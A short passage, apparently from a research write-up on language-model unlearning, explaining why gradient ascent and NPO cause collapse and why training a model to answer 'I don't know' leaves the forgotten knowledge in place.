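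The next-token probabilities explain this behaviour. Ascent and NPO left the model extremely certain about its first token, with very high logits on a few tokens that were often rare or irrelevant. Training had pushed down the tokens that begin the correct answers, along with the letters A to D, but not E. On open questions, NPO models sometimes produced runs of repeated symbols. They also lost much of their general knowledge and their ability to follow instructions. NPO was meant to prevent these symptoms of collapse, but they appeared on this benchmark, where the forget set is a broad field of knowledge instead of a few invented authors.

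Gu and colleagues also count a fluent wrong answer as dishonest, which is a different standard from TOFU's. A bounded loss can't teach a model to refuse honestly under either standard, because it only lowers the probability of the text it is given. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, training the model to say "I don't know" did not solve this. The model often refused, but it still answered many of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it still had the knowledge.
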